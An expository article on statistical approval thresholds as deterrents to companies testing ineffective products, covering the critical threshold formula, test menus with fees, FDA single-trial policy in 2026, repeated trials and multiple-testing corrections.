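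Suppose a trial costs $5 million, approval is worth $100 million and the test approves 0.5% of bad products. If the company also gains $3 million from running the trial, whatever the result, the limit on the share of false approvals rises from 10% to 25%. With a benefit of $4.5 million, the limit is 100%. If the benefit exceeds $5 million, even a company that knows its product is bad makes money from the trial, and no test is strict enough to deter it. Checking whether companies are profitable won't reveal the problem, because the benefit can more than cover what they lose on approvals.

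As with the deterrence level, C has to be what each applicant actually spent, because companies can choose cheaper trials. In the model in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, a company that knows its product is below the required standard either doesn't apply or chooses the smallest trial the regulator allows. If that trial costs $1 million and approval is again worth $100 million, the limit on the share of false approvals under a 0.5% test is 50%. Using an average trial cost of $5 million instead would give 10%.

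## Choosing the threshold when good applicants may stay away

A regulator can reduce false approvals by tightening the test, but this also drives away companies whose products might be good. Suppose a trial costs $5 million, approval is worth $100 million, and 1,000 companies each give their product a 10% chance of being good. Good products have an effect of 2 standard errors and bad ones an effect of −1. Under a 5% test, a good product passes 64% of the time and each company expects a profit of about $1.8 million, so all of them apply. The regulator then approves about 64 good products and four bad ones. Under a 1% test, a good product passes 37% of the time and each company expects to lose $1.2 million, so none of them apply.

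The public loses 64 good products that don't appear in the regulator's records. A false approval may be discovered when patients fail to improve, but when a company never applies, there is no failed trial or refusal to investigate.

### Counting the products that never arrive

The model in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* includes these missing products in the regulator's loss. The regulator announces a p-value threshold, α, and companies choose their own trial sizes. Each company bases its choices on a private belief about the share of patients its product helps, and the model assumes this belief is correct.

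Let μ be the product's success rate, m the success rate of existing treatments, and n the number of patients. The company's chance of passing is approximately

Φ( [√n × (μ − m) − z × s] / σ ),

where Φ gives the share of a normal curve below a point, z is the cut-off for the threshold, and s and σ are the standard deviations of a single patient's outcome under the existing treatment and the new one. With revenue R, fixed cost c₀ and a cost of c per patient, the company expects a profit of

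R × (chance of passing) − c₀ − c × n.

A company enters if its best trial size gives a profit of at least zero. A company with a bad product picks the smallest trial allowed, because more data would only make the product's weakness clearer. A company with a better product adds patients until one more would cost as much as it adds to expected revenue.

The regulator chooses α to minimize a weighted sum of two error rates: the share of bad products it approves, and the share of good products it doesn't approve, whether they failed the test or were never submitted. Each rate is a share of its own group, so a regulator who expects ten bad products for every good one has to account for that ratio in the weights.

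### The critical threshold

The critical threshold α̂ is the one at which a product exactly as good as existing treatments just breaks even. The paper finds it with three nested searches: over thresholds, over products to find the worst one whose maker would enter, and over trial sizes. But the model also yields a simple formula. A product with μ = m passes with probability α however large the trial, so its maker picks the smallest one, and it breaks even when

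α̂ = (c₀ + c × smallest allowed n) / R.

This is the deterrence level for the cheapest permitted trial.

As with Tetenov's fully deterrent test, lowering the threshold below α̂ can only lose good products, because the bad ones already stay away. The best threshold is therefore never below α̂, whatever the regulator's weights and prior. Above α̂, every good product enters, so loosening the test never raises the share of good products that the regulator misses, but it lets in more bad ones.

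In a hypothetical example, existing treatments work for 50% of patients. A trial costs $5 million plus $50,000 per patient and needs at least 100 patients. A product that passes brings in $200 million in revenue, so α̂ is 5%. Half of the good products work for 52% of patients and half for 55%. The success rates of bad products are spread evenly between 45% and 50%.

| Threshold | Product with a 52% success rate | Product with a 55% success rate | Good products that stay away | Good products that apply and fail | Bad products that win approval |
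|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Stays away | 1,290 patients, passes 90% | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| 5% | 760 patients, passes 29% | 920 patients, passes 92% | 0% | 39% | 0% |
| 10% | 1,020 patients, passes 50% | 750 patients, passes 93% | 0% | 29% | 2.6% |

Raising the threshold from 1% to 5% adds no false approvals and increases the share of good products approved from 45% to 61%. Raising it further to 10% approves more good products but also adds false approvals. Tetenov's regulator with a prior always set the threshold slightly above α̂, because the first bad products to enter did almost no harm. In this model every false approval counts equally, so the regulator may do best to stop exactly at α̂. In the example, it should stay at 5% if it gives the false approval rate at least nine times the weight of the other error. At six to one, the best threshold is about 6%, and at three to one about 8%.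 There is no formula for deciding whether, and how far, to go above α̂, so the regulator has to compare thresholds numerically, using a prior over product quality.

In the table, the failure rate among good applicants rises from one in ten under the 1% test to four in ten under the 5% test, because modestly good products have started to apply. The looser test approves more good products, but a regulator that looked only at its own records would probably conclude, wrongly, that it treats them worse. In the paper's examples, where success rates cluster around a chosen average, the failure rate rises this way when the average product is only slightly better than existing treatments. When most products are much better, it falls steadily as the test loosens.

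### When a looser test lowers the chance of passing

*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* warns in its introduction that a looser threshold could lower a company's chance of passing, but later proves that this can't happen to a good product in its model, where every patient costs the same. A looser test reduces the number of patients a company needs for any given chance of passing. It also makes each further percentage point cheaper, so the company never settles for a lower chance than before. (The published proof assumes that each extra patient adds less than the last, which contradicts the paper's own analysis of trial size, but the result holds without that assumption.)

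The company may even enroll more patients. In the table, the trial for the product with a 52% success rate grows when the threshold rises from 5% to 10%, because the product is then close enough to the cut-off for extra data to help it more.

Loosening the test can lower an applicant's chance of passing only if larger trials come with steep discounts or in fixed sizes. The discount would have to be steep enough that an extra patient in a trial four times as big costs less than half as much. Fixed sizes seem more likely in practice. The company with an excellent product in the earlier example chose a $5 million trial over a $20 million one because it had a 91% chance of passing the small trial's 5% test. If the regulator applied a 1% test to both trials, the product would pass the small one only 75% of the time and the large one almost always. With approval worth $100 million, the extra 25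 percentage points would justify spending another $15 million, so the company would choose the large trial. Loosening the test from 1% to 5% would therefore lower its chance of approval from nearly 100% to 91%.

### Does 5% fit the drug market?

The paper compares the critical threshold with the conventional 5% for cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines. It takes rough costs and revenues from public sources and calculates α̂ over a range of values. The table below applies the formula to those figures but leaves out the cost per patient.

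| | Median fixed cost (range) | Revenue if approved | α̂ at typical values | α̂ across the full ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | $648m ($150m–$1bn) | $1.5bn–$50bn, often $10bn–$15bn | 4.3%–6.5% | 0.3%–67% |
| Heart | $141m ($74m–$183m) | $1bn–$10bn, median $3.56bn | 4.0% | 0.7%–18% |
| Vaccines | $886m ($100m–$1bn) | $6.9bn–$36.9bn | 2.4%–13% | 0.3%–14% |

According to the paper, 5% is about the right threshold for a drug with the median revenue in each category, which suggests that the model roughly captures the economics of drug approval. A cancer drug that would earn $5 billion has a critical threshold of about 13%, so a 5% test may deter companies from testing effective drugs with small markets. The paper proposes a looser threshold or a trial subsidy for such drugs. With a 5% test, the subsidy would have to cover about $400 million of the $648 million cost to make every good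 $5 billion drug worth testing. A larger subsidy would start to attract null applicants. Loosening the test to 13% would bring in the same good drugs without public money.

The match with 5% is weak evidence for the model, though. The exercise contains no data on individual applications, and the paper's checklist describes the experiments as "just plotting analytical results". The ranges are wide enough to fit almost any convention. The revenue figures are also skewed towards successful drugs. Those for heart drugs come from a ranking of the top 15 by 2022 sales, which probably reflects one year's sales of best-sellers and not the lifetime revenue of a typical drug. For cancer drugs, the paper also cites median revenue of $1.6 billion over four years, which would put α̂ at about 40%. The α̂ for heart drugs also depends on the cost per patient, and would rise from 4.0% to 7.6% if the smallest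 acceptable trial had 1,000 patients at $128,000 each.

The model also does not predict that the median drug should have a critical threshold of 5%. A drug with an 80% chance of passing is worth testing if its revenue is 1.25 times its cost, whereas α̂ equals 5% only when revenue is 20 times cost. And if 5% is right for the median drug, it is too strict for the half of the market that earns less and too loose for the other half.

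The paper answers the second problem by arguing that an ineffective drug would rarely become a blockbuster, because doctors and safety monitoring after approval would expose it. That's plausible, but it changes which revenue belongs in the formula. Deterrence depends on what an ineffective drug would earn before anyone found out, and lists of successful drugs don't include that figure. If an ineffective drug earned a fifth as much as an effective one, the critical threshold would be five times higher.

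The fixed costs have a similar problem because they include all research and development spending, and only money that a company has yet to spend can deter it. If a company had only $65 million of a cancer drug's $648 million cost left to spend, its critical threshold would be a tenth of the figure in the table.

The published version adds that small errors in costs and revenues have only a limited effect. This is true of the formula, where a 10% error in either moves α̂ by about 10%, but the uncertainties here are much larger than 10%.

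Estimating how many good drugs a 5% test keeps away would require data on which drugs companies abandoned and why, or a change in the threshold that let researchers compare applications before and after. The exercise has neither, and even perfect figures for approved drugs wouldn't be enough without one of them. It also treats approval as a single 5% test. The paper notes that the FDA typically asks for two successful trials, and a useless drug would pass two independent 5% tests only 0.25% of the time.

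### Selling a looser test

A single threshold must apply to companies with very different prospects. The menus in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* instead offer looser tests to more confident companies, and a higher price for those tests can keep less confident companies from claiming the same confidence.

Suppose confident companies give their product a 50% chance of being good, and doubtful companies give theirs 30%. Good products have an effect of one standard error, approval is worth $100 million, and the regulator wants no more than about 25% of approvals to be false. Here the paper calculates thresholds of 18% for confident companies and 2% for doubtful ones. The regulator could offer the 2% test for $5 million, the cost of the trial, and the 18% test for $30 million, of which $25 million is a fee.

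| Company | Chance of passing 2% test | Expected profit | Chance of passing 18% test | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 8.3% | $3.3m | 35.7% | $5.7m |
| Doubtful | 5.8% | $0.8m | 28.6% | −$1.4m |
| Knows its product is bad | 2% | −$3m | 18% | −$12m |

Each company picks the test meant for it, and null applicants stay away. The sorting works because the looser test raises a good product's chance of passing by 39 percentage points and a bad product's by 16. Confident companies therefore gain more from it on average (27 points, against 23 for doubtful ones) and will pay more for it. At any price between about $27.8 million and $32.4 million, confident companies choose the looser test and doubtful ones choose the 2% test. The regulator can't charge the full $35.7 million that the looser test is worth to a confident company, because the company would then take the 2% test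 and keep $3.3 million.

The usual deterrence rule still applies to each option separately. An 18% test is safe at a price of $30 million because that is 30% of the value of approval, and 30% is more than 18%.

In the paper's graph of two kinds of applicant, a single threshold falls well below the best achievable trade-off between false and true approvals. In the example, with 100 companies of each kind, 80 products are good and 120 are bad. The menu approves about 31 good products and 10 bad ones, while a single 7% test approves only 26 good products and about 8.5 bad ones. About a quarter of approvals are bad products in both cases. Part of the menu's advantage comes from approving more products overall. But if the regulator tightens both of the menu's tests until the menu approves no more bad products than the single test, the menu still approves about 28 good ones.

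At a price of $5 million, the single 7% test would also attract companies that know their products are bad, because 7% is above the 5% deterrence level. Without fees, the loosest single test that keeps these companies out is the 5% test, which approves about 21 good products and 6 bad ones.

The menu also turns away some good products. A company that gives its product a 20% chance of being good would expect to lose money on either option, though it would apply under a 5% test costing $5 million. The regulator excludes such companies on purpose, because about 35% of their approvals would be false even with the 2% test. An even stricter test would meet the target, but the companies would need a subsidy to take it.

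### Which menus work

If the regulator can set both prices and rewards, it can get applicants with every degree of confidence to choose different tests. But the market usually sets the reward for a drug, and then the regulator can't offer very loose tests. Confident companies have reason to pay extra for a higher threshold only if it helps good products more than bad ones. When good products have an effect of one standard error, that holds only up to a threshold of about 31%. With an effect of two standard errors, the limit is about 16%, because good products are already likely to pass and gain less from further leniency. Better data make the effect larger relative to the standard error, so they narrow the range of tests the regulator can sell.

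Varying the reward while keeping the price fixed doesn't work for ordinary tests. Moving from the 2% test to the 18% test multiplies a confident company's chance of passing by 4.3 and a doubtful company's by about 5. So if the looser test came with a smaller reward instead of a higher price, it would appeal more to doubtful companies than to confident ones.

A drug agency might charge the higher price as a down payment or, as the paper suggests, require extra trial work. A payment is hard on small companies, which may be confident but unable to risk $30 million. Extra trial work produces more data, so the agency would have to recalculate the thresholds.

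The prices also depend on the value of approval. If approval is worth $200 million but the regulator believes it is worth $100 million, doubtful companies expect about $27 million from the 18% test and only $7 million from the 2% test, so they all buy the 18% test, and 44% of the approvals they win are false.

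## Whether drug-approval standards deter

Two studies have estimated whether American drug-approval standards deter applicants whose drugs don't work. Tetenov finds that for an average drug, a conventional test is stricter than deterrence requires. Bates and colleagues find that the FDA's loosest practices could make it profitable to test a placebo. Their findings differ because they put different values into the same formula, cost divided by gain.

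### An average drug

Tetenov looks at Phase III, the last stage of trials before approval. A survey of drug companies that DiMasi and colleagues published in 2003 gives an average Phase III cost of $119.2 million. The companies answered in confidence, so Tetenov can't match the cost of any one drug's trials with that drug's profit. For the average profit he substitutes the survey's average spending on research and development per approved drug, $802 million. He bases this on a 2002 study by Grabowski, Vernon and DiMasi, who found that drugs launched in the early 1990s earned only slightly more than they had cost to develop ($525 million against $480 million). The deterrence level is then

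119.2 / 802 = 14.9%.

If profits stay close to development costs, a general rise in costs raises both numbers and does not change the ratio. The 14.9% may therefore be less out of date than the dollar figures behind it.

The average hides a very uneven market. Drugs in the top tenth by sales sell 5.5 times as much as the average drug, and for them Tetenov gets

119.2 / (5.5 × 802) = 2.7%.

A single 5% test would not deter an applicant with an ineffective drug and a market that large, but a 1% test would. The same figure implies that the other nine-tenths of drugs sell about half the average. If profits follow sales, the deterrence level for those drugs is about 30%, six times the conventional 5%.

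A regulator that must use a conventional test can instead change the applicant's cost and gain. Tetenov's example is the Orphan Drug Act, an American law intended to make trials cheaper and approval more valuable for drugs that treat rare diseases. Suppose such a drug needs a $50 million trial and would earn $250 million if approved, so its deterrence level is 20%. If the government pays half the trial's cost and longer market protection doubles the earnings, the deterrence level falls to 5%. A 5% test then no longer deters good applicants that a 20% test would have attracted.

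### A placebo in a cheap trial

Bates and colleagues ask what a company would expect to earn by putting a known placebo through Phase III. They assume a total cost of $50 million, one estimate of the median cost of the trials that support an approval. Other estimates run from a median of $20 million for a single trial to averages of $255 million and $291 million for the whole phase. Bates and colleagues choose a low figure because a company with a placebo would look for a small, cheap trial.

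The FDA doesn't follow a fixed formula, so they simplify its practice into three rules:

- Under the standard rule, two independent trials must each succeed at the usual 5% two-sided level. A placebo has a 2.5% chance of a favorable result in each, or 0.0625% in both.
- Under the "modernized" rule, one trial must succeed at a 1% two-sided level, which a placebo does 0.5% of the time.
- Under the "high-discretion accelerated" rule, the company runs two trials and needs only one success at the 5% level. A placebo manages this 4.94% of the time.

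The break-even profit is the $50 million cost divided by the placebo's chance of approval.

| Rule | Expected profit if approval is worth $1bn | If worth $10bn | If worth $100bn | Break-even profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −$49m | −$44m | +$13m | $80bn |
| Modernized | −$45m | 0 | +$450m | $10bn |
| Accelerated | −$1m | +$444m | +$4.9bn | about $1bn |

The standard rule deters null applicants in almost any realistic market. A few drugs have had sales above $100 billion, but a placebo would have to make $80 billion in profit before doctors and insurers lost faith in it. The modernized rule also looks safe for most drugs. In a survey that Bates and colleagues cite, every drug outside cancer and rare diseases that was approved on a single trial from 2012 to 2016 had a p-value below 0.005, which is stricter than this rule requires.

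The accelerated rule does not deter a company with an ineffective drug if the drug's market would be that of an ordinary successful one. Bates and colleagues say that the rule is looser than the FDA's typical behavior, but they point to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the agency approved after one trial succeeded and another failed. A company deciding whether to pay for a trial could not rely on one such approval as a rule.

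Replacing only Tetenov's trial cost with $50 million lowers his deterrence level from 14.9% to 6.2%. Also raising the profit to $10 billion lowers it to 0.5%, so most of the gap between the two calculations comes from the size of the market. The age of Tetenov's data explains little of the difference, since DiMasi's newer 2016 survey puts Phase III at $255 million, more than twice the figure Tetenov used. Bates and colleagues get a lower cost because they consider the trial that a bluffing company would choose.

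The low cost and the large market are the right figures for checking whether anyone could profit from a placebo. Tetenov's averages are better for judging how much stricter the test is than it needs to be to deter a typical applicant.

Both calculations probably overstate a company's incentive to test a drug it knows is ineffective. They use the profits of successful drugs and, as Bates and colleagues acknowledge, leave out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation, and insurers who pay little for doubtful drugs. If testing a known placebo carried an expected penalty of $50 million, every break-even profit in the table would double.

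### The case for looser tests

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat concluded from their loss-based thresholds that the FDA is too strict about drugs for deadly diseases and too lenient about some other drugs. According to Bates and colleagues, the three recommend thresholds from 1% to 30%, depending on the class of drug.

Bates and colleagues reply that this analysis leaves out the threshold's effect on who applies. If a trial costs $50 million, a company with an ineffective drug breaks even at a 1% false-positive rate when approval is worth $5 billion, but at a 30% rate when approval is worth only $167 million. A threshold that is right for the drugs now in trials could therefore attract companies whose drugs would never have reached a trial under the old, stricter one.

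The looser test does harm overall only if it draws enough useless drugs into trials. Suppose that half of the drugs now in trials for a severe disease work, and that approving one of these does ten times as much good as approving a useless drug does harm. A good drug has a 90% chance of passing a 2.5% test and a 99.7% chance of passing a 30% test. If the harm from approving one useless drug counts as 1, the looser test adds 0.97 of benefit for each good drug and 0.275 of harm for each useless drug already in trials, a net gain of 0.69 per good drug. Each additional useless drug that enters adds 0.30 of expected harm, so the gain disappears once about 2.3 of them enter for every good drug.

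That is not many, given how many failed drug candidates companies have. But Bates and colleagues don't estimate how many would enter, and their reply doesn't apply where the market is small. If a drug for a rare cancer would earn $150 million, a $50 million trial deters null applicants even under a 30% test. The loss-based threshold and the deterrence level conflict mainly for severe diseases with many patients.

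### One trial as the default

In February 2026 the FDA's leaders announced a looser standard for a different reason. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) said the agency would by default require one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence. Martin Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad ran its center for biological products such as vaccines and gene therapies. Confirmatory evidence can include laboratory work on how the drug acts, animal studies, results for related diseases or similar drugs, and data from routine care. The law has allowed approval on this basis since 1997, but before the announcement companies had to persuade the agency that a second trial was unnecessary.

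Prasad and Makary say that dropping the second trial will lower costs and bring drugs to market sooner. They put the cost of one pivotal trial, the kind that supports an approval, at $30 million to $150 million. They also think reviewers can examine one trial more carefully than two, and that a second trial is no protection if both have a poor control group or a badly chosen outcome. The agency would still ask for more trials in some cases, such as when a drug's mechanism is unclear or the trial measured only a short-term outcome.

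They accept that a second trial reduces false positives for inert substances from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. In their view, this was a powerful reason to require two trials when developers tested substances that were inert or had almost no promise. Modern developers understand their drugs better, so this protection matters less.

The deterrence argument casts doubt on this step. If companies rarely bring inert substances to late-stage trials, one reason may be that requiring two trials made it unprofitable. Removing the second trial could then bring back the applicants whose absence is supposed to make that trial unnecessary. Prasad and Makary expect "a surge in drug development", so they think companies respond to the standard. They don't discuss whether the additional drugs will be as promising as current ones.

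The table shows how much the change could matter if each trial costs $25 million, half of Bates and colleagues' $50 million for two.

| Rule | Null applicant's cost | Chance that a useless drug passes | Break-even profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both paid for in advance | $50m | 0.0625% | $80bn |
| Two trials, stopping if the first fails | $25.6m on average | 0.0625% | $41bn |
| One trial, same total spending | $50m | 2.5% | $2bn |
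| One trial, half the spending | $25m | 2.5% | $1bn |
| One trial with p below 0.005 | $25m | 0.25% | $10bn |

If approval required only one trial at the usual significance level, the break-even profit would be $1 billion to $2 billion, which an ordinary successful drug could earn. With Prasad and Makary's cost figures, it would be $1.2 billion to $6 billion. With Tetenov's older averages, a 2.5% test would still narrowly deter an applicant with an ineffective drug and a top-decile market, because the deterrence level for that applicant is 2.7%.

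The change from two trials to one matters more for companies that are unsure about their drugs. For a $1 billion market and $50 million of spending, it raises the upper limit on the share of approvals that are false, αR/C, from about 1% to 50%. With $25 million of spending, the one-trial limit is 100%, so it no longer restricts that share.

These figures exaggerate the change in practice. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports that, by the research firm AgencyIQ's count, 66% of the new drugs approved by the FDA's main drug center in 2024 relied on a single trial. One trial was already common for cancer and rare diseases. The new default could make more difference in psychiatry, metabolic disease and immunology, where the FDA has more often asked for two. These fields include very common diseases, such as diabetes, for which a useless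 drug could earn the most.

Most critics raised other objections. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, quotes Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, who asked what data the decision was based on and whether Prasad and Makary had consulted anyone. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the factors Prasad and Makary listed reasonable but wanted far more detail. He also noted that many of the single heart disease trials he had worked on were large enough to meet the statistical standard of two trials. Richard Pazdur, who had briefly run the main drug center, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the shift and how it became public were among his reasons for leaving the agency.

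### When the company gets its confirmatory evidence

Confirmatory evidence could restore much of the deterrent that the second trial provided. Suppose one useless drug in ten would produce convincing confirmatory evidence by luck, independently of the trial. A useless drug then has a 0.25% chance of meeting both requirements, and the break-even profit for a $25 million trial rises from $1 billion to $10 billion.

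This works only if the company must pay for the trial before it knows the other evidence. Often it already knows, because laboratory studies, animal studies and small early trials come first. The one null applicant in ten that gets lucky early results then faces only the 2.5% test, so its break-even profit is $1 billion again. The requirement still keeps out the other nine, but it does not deter the one that remains. A second trial deters more reliably because nobody knows its result when the first one starts.

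Bayesian methods raise the same difficulty. Prasad and Makary write that a Bayesian reading of a trial increasingly captures much of what makes a result credible, and they cite the FDA's January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian methods. A Bayesian rule might approve a drug when the posterior probability that it works exceeds 97.5%. A null applicant would still want to know how often such a rule approves a useless drug, and that depends on the prior.

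With a flat prior and normal data, the rule is the same as a one-sided 2.5% test. If the prior instead comes from an earlier trial of the same size that found an effect of two standard errors, the new trial needs an estimate of only 0.77 standard errors, which a useless drug achieves 22% of the time. For a company that has privately learned that the early result was a fluke, the break-even profit of a $50 million trial falls from $2 billion to about $230 million. The posterior summarizes the public data reasonably well but leaves out what the company knows. An agency that wanted both a Bayesian analysis and a deterrent could calculate the rule's false positive rate given the early results and keep it below the deterrence level.

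### What the FDA did next

In June 2026 the FDA published a revised draft of its general guidance on evidence of effectiveness. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026), a legal commentary, notes that the draft treats one trial plus confirmatory evidence as a routine path to approval but does not explicitly make it the default. A company can combine one trial with strong confirmatory evidence from elsewhere, or a "highly persuasive" trial with early-phase evidence. A highly persuasive trial should, among other things, meet a stringent significance level, and this would bring the standard closer to the last row of the table above than to a bare 2.5% test.

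The draft also ties approval less closely to a fixed error rate. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) reports that a p-value above the usual one-sided 0.025 may sometimes be acceptable, while 0.025 may not be strict enough for a drug that seemed unlikely to work before the trial. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) adds that a drug with greater risks may need a larger and more certain benefit.

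Both adjustments make sense for a regulator who weighs the probability and the harm of a mistake. A stricter test for unpromising drugs would also deter some companies from reviving abandoned candidates. But deterrence requires a stricter test when the market is larger or the trial is cheaper, however promising the drug looks. If a trial costs $25 million and the market is worth $5 billion, the false-positive rate must be no higher than 0.5% to deter a company from testing a drug it knows is ineffective. That company also has a strong incentive to persuade the agency that its drug looked promising all along.

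The draft can still be revised, and even final FDA guidance doesn't bind the agency or companies. The February announcement had even less legal standing. *One and Done* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, points out that the agency could reverse it at any time without a formal process. Makary and Prasad have since left the FDA.

Their successors have already changed course on individual drugs. BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis on board with regulatory framework tailored to rare disease therapies* describes the case of uniQure's gene therapy for Huntington's disease. Under Makary and Prasad, the FDA insisted on a new trial in which some patients would have sham surgery. Under Prasad's successor, Karim Mikhail, it decided the existing data, which compare treated patients with patients outside the trial, were enough for a review. The company applied for approval in September 2026.

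Approving a drug despite a disappointing trial may well be the better decision for patients with a fatal disease and few options, but it weakens deterrence because applicants can no longer count on the announced standard. A company that knows its drug is ineffective will put its chance of approval above 2.5% if it expects the agency to relent. If it expects new demands instead, it will put that chance lower, but companies with good drugs will also lower their estimates of their own chances.

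### Do companies test drugs they believe are useless?

Neither Tetenov nor Bates and colleagues identify a company that paid for a late-stage trial of a drug it believed to be useless. They calculate only when such a trial would be profitable. Companies are seldom certain about their drugs, but Bates and colleagues still think the danger is real because there is "a seemingly infinite supply of abandoned drug candidates" that a loose standard might tempt companies to test.

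Failure rates can't show whether approval standards deter null applicants, but internal documents could, if they showed that a company's own scientists no longer expected a drug to work before the trial began. Without such documents, one could check whether null applicants are most common where trials are cheap, approval is valuable and the FDA accepts a single trial, and rare where it requires two, as deterrence predicts.

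The FDA's new one-trial default could provide a test of deterrence if the agency applies it more in some fields than in others. Researchers would have to check whether more of the approved drugs turned out to be useless in the fields that moved to one trial. A rise in the number of trials would not be enough evidence, since a looser standard also attracts companies with modestly good drugs, which often fail too. Prasad and Makary say the agency is starting to collect better data on all drugs after approval, which could make the comparison possible. It would take years, and researchers would still have to separate companies that knew their drugs were useless from those that were too hopeful.

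## Applicants with more than one chance

The FDA's new default sets how many trials a company must run, but a company can run more than that and rely on the one that succeeds. It can also test several claims in one study, or check the results during a trial and stop when they look good. Each of these gives a useless product more chances to pass, but the effect on deterrence depends on whether the company pays for each extra chance.

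### Running the trial again

Suppose a trial costs $10 million, approval is worth $100 million, and the test has a size of 5%. A company with a useless drug plans to run up to ten trials and stop at the first success. Its chance of approval rises from 5% to about 40%, but it expects to run about eight trials, which cost $80 million. Its expected loss is therefore about $40 million, eight times the expected loss from a single trial.

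Repeating a losing trial doesn't help, as Tetenov noted, because the company's expected profit, however often it tries, is

(expected number of trials) × (0.05 × 100 − 10),

and the second factor is negative whenever the size is below the deterrence level. The regulator doesn't need to tighten the test for companies that may try again, as long as each attempt costs the full amount. The 40% still matters if a company wrongly believes that its drug works, because that company will pay for the repeats.

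Tetenov notes that some good applicants would find it profitable to retry after a failure. In the example of the $5 million trial with a 5% test, a product with an effect of one standard error passes 26% of the time. If its maker keeps trying until it passes, it can expect to run about four trials, costing $19 million in total, and to make a profit of $81 million, compared with $21 million from a single attempt. Retries would therefore greatly reduce the number of good products that a strict test keeps from the public, but they would also cause delay and duplicate trials. Tetenov's propositions cover only a single trial, so they don't establish which test is best when good applicants can retry.

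A regulator might prefer to pool the old and new data instead of ignoring the failure, but this can encourage applicants to retest a useless drug. Suppose such a drug just misses a 10% test, with an estimate of 1.2 standard errors against a cut-off of 1.28. If the regulator pools this trial with a second one of equal size and applies the same cut-off, the drug has a 27% chance of passing. The second trial costs $10 million and is worth $27 million on average, whereas a trial judged on its own would only break even.

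The argument also fails if the second trial is cheaper than the first, perhaps because the sites and staff are already in place. The extreme case is a rerun that costs almost nothing, as with many automated tests of AI models. With a 5% test and approval worth $100 million, a null applicant loses $1 million on average from a $6 million trial. But if it can run a second trial for $3 million after a failure, it makes about $0.9 million on average overall. The regulator can restore deterrence by testing the second trial at 3%, since a 3% chance of $100 million is worth no more than the $3 million the trial costs.

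### Several claims in one study

A company may test one drug in five groups of patients, or five drugs in one trial, and seek a separate approval for each. Suppose the study costs $10 million in total and each approval is worth $100 million. If all five claims are false and each passes with probability α, the company expects to earn 5 × α × 100 million dollars. It stays away if

500 × α ≤ 10, so α ≤ 2%.

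With a single claim, the limit would be 10%. If testing the five claims cost $50 million instead, the limit for each would also be 10%, because the company would have paid for every extra chance. These limits hold even if the five results are correlated, since the average total earnings are still the sum of the average earnings from each claim.

Viviano and colleagues build their theory of multiple testing on this calculation. For J equally valuable claims, a study cost of C and a benefit of b per approval, their level for each claim is

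C / (b × J).

Statisticians usually adjust for multiple tests because more tests raise the chance of at least one error. The FDA gave a similar reason when it called for adjustments in 2022. Viviano and colleagues reply that anyone who makes more decisions is more likely to make at least one mistake, but that this doesn't determine how to make each decision. In their model, the case for adjusting depends on how much of the study's cost is fixed regardless of the number of claims. If the whole cost is fixed, the significance level should be divided by the number of claims, which is the standard Bonferroni correction. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of claims, no adjustment is needed. By the same reasoning, separate studies need an adjustment only if they share costs.

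The answer also depends on what the company gains from a second approval. Suppose it needs only one approval to stay solvent, and further approvals add nothing. The regulator then has to limit the chance that at least one false claim passes (the family-wise error rate). With five independent claims and the $10 million study, that chance must be at most 10%, which allows about 2.1% per claim.

Testing several claims also creates a problem, because a company may run a study for the sake of one good claim and add some bad ones. Suppose one claim has an effect of 2 standard errors and four have effects of −0.5. Under five 2% tests, the good claim passes 48% of the time and each bad one about 0.5% of the time. The company makes about $40 million on average, so it runs the study. At least one bad claim is approved in about 2% of such studies. The expected benefit to the public from the good claim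 is 0.96, and the expected harm from the four bad ones is only 0.01.

Viviano and colleagues prove that the public never loses on average from a study that a company finds worth running, even if some of the company's claims are beneficial and others harmful. They assume that benefits and harms add up across claims, that the estimates are normally distributed and equally precise, and that the company earns the same amount per user from every claim. If a company earned more per user from its worst claims, the guarantee could fail.

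### What the cost data imply

To apply the formula to drugs, Viviano and colleagues use published costs from 31,000 American clinical trials run between 2004 and 2012. On average, 46% of the cost of a Phase III trial was fixed, and the rest varied with the number of patients or sites. They assume that a typical trial tests about three subgroups and calculate how the cost per claim falls as the number of claims grows.

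They also estimate that doubling the number of treatments in a development economics experiment raises its cost by only about 9% to 16%, based on funding proposals submitted to the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab, a research network, from 2009 to 2021. The table starts from a 5% level for a single claim. The column for development experiments uses a cost increase of 11% per doubling, near the middle of their estimates. The last column shows the Šidák correction, which holds the family-wise error rate at exactly 5% when the tests are independent.

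| Claims in the study | Drug trials | Development experiments | Šidák correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Very many | 1.4% | near 0 | near 0 |

For drug trials, the usual correction is stricter than deterrence requires. The level needed for deterrence never falls below 1.4%, because the company has to pay for new patients with each new claim. For development experiments, the usual correction is about right.

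The drug figures depend on that assumption about new patients. If a company instead divides one group of patients by age or sex, the extra claims cost it almost nothing, and the full Bonferroni correction applies. The estimates also use industry-average costs, and a trial with more patients per claim would justify a looser level. With two claims and a starting level of 2.5%, the model gives 1.6% for a trial of ordinary size and 2.3% for one with twice as many patients per claim.

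A rule based on the number of claims in a study would also give companies a reason to disguise one study as several. If the company with five false claims reported its $10 million study as five separate $10 million studies, the regulator would test each claim at 10%. The company would then expect $50 million in revenue and $40 million in profit. Viviano and colleagues suggest requiring companies to disclose what each trial costs. They expect disguised studies of one drug in several populations to be easier to detect than those of several drugs in one population, because the regulator can match the drug's chemical formula.

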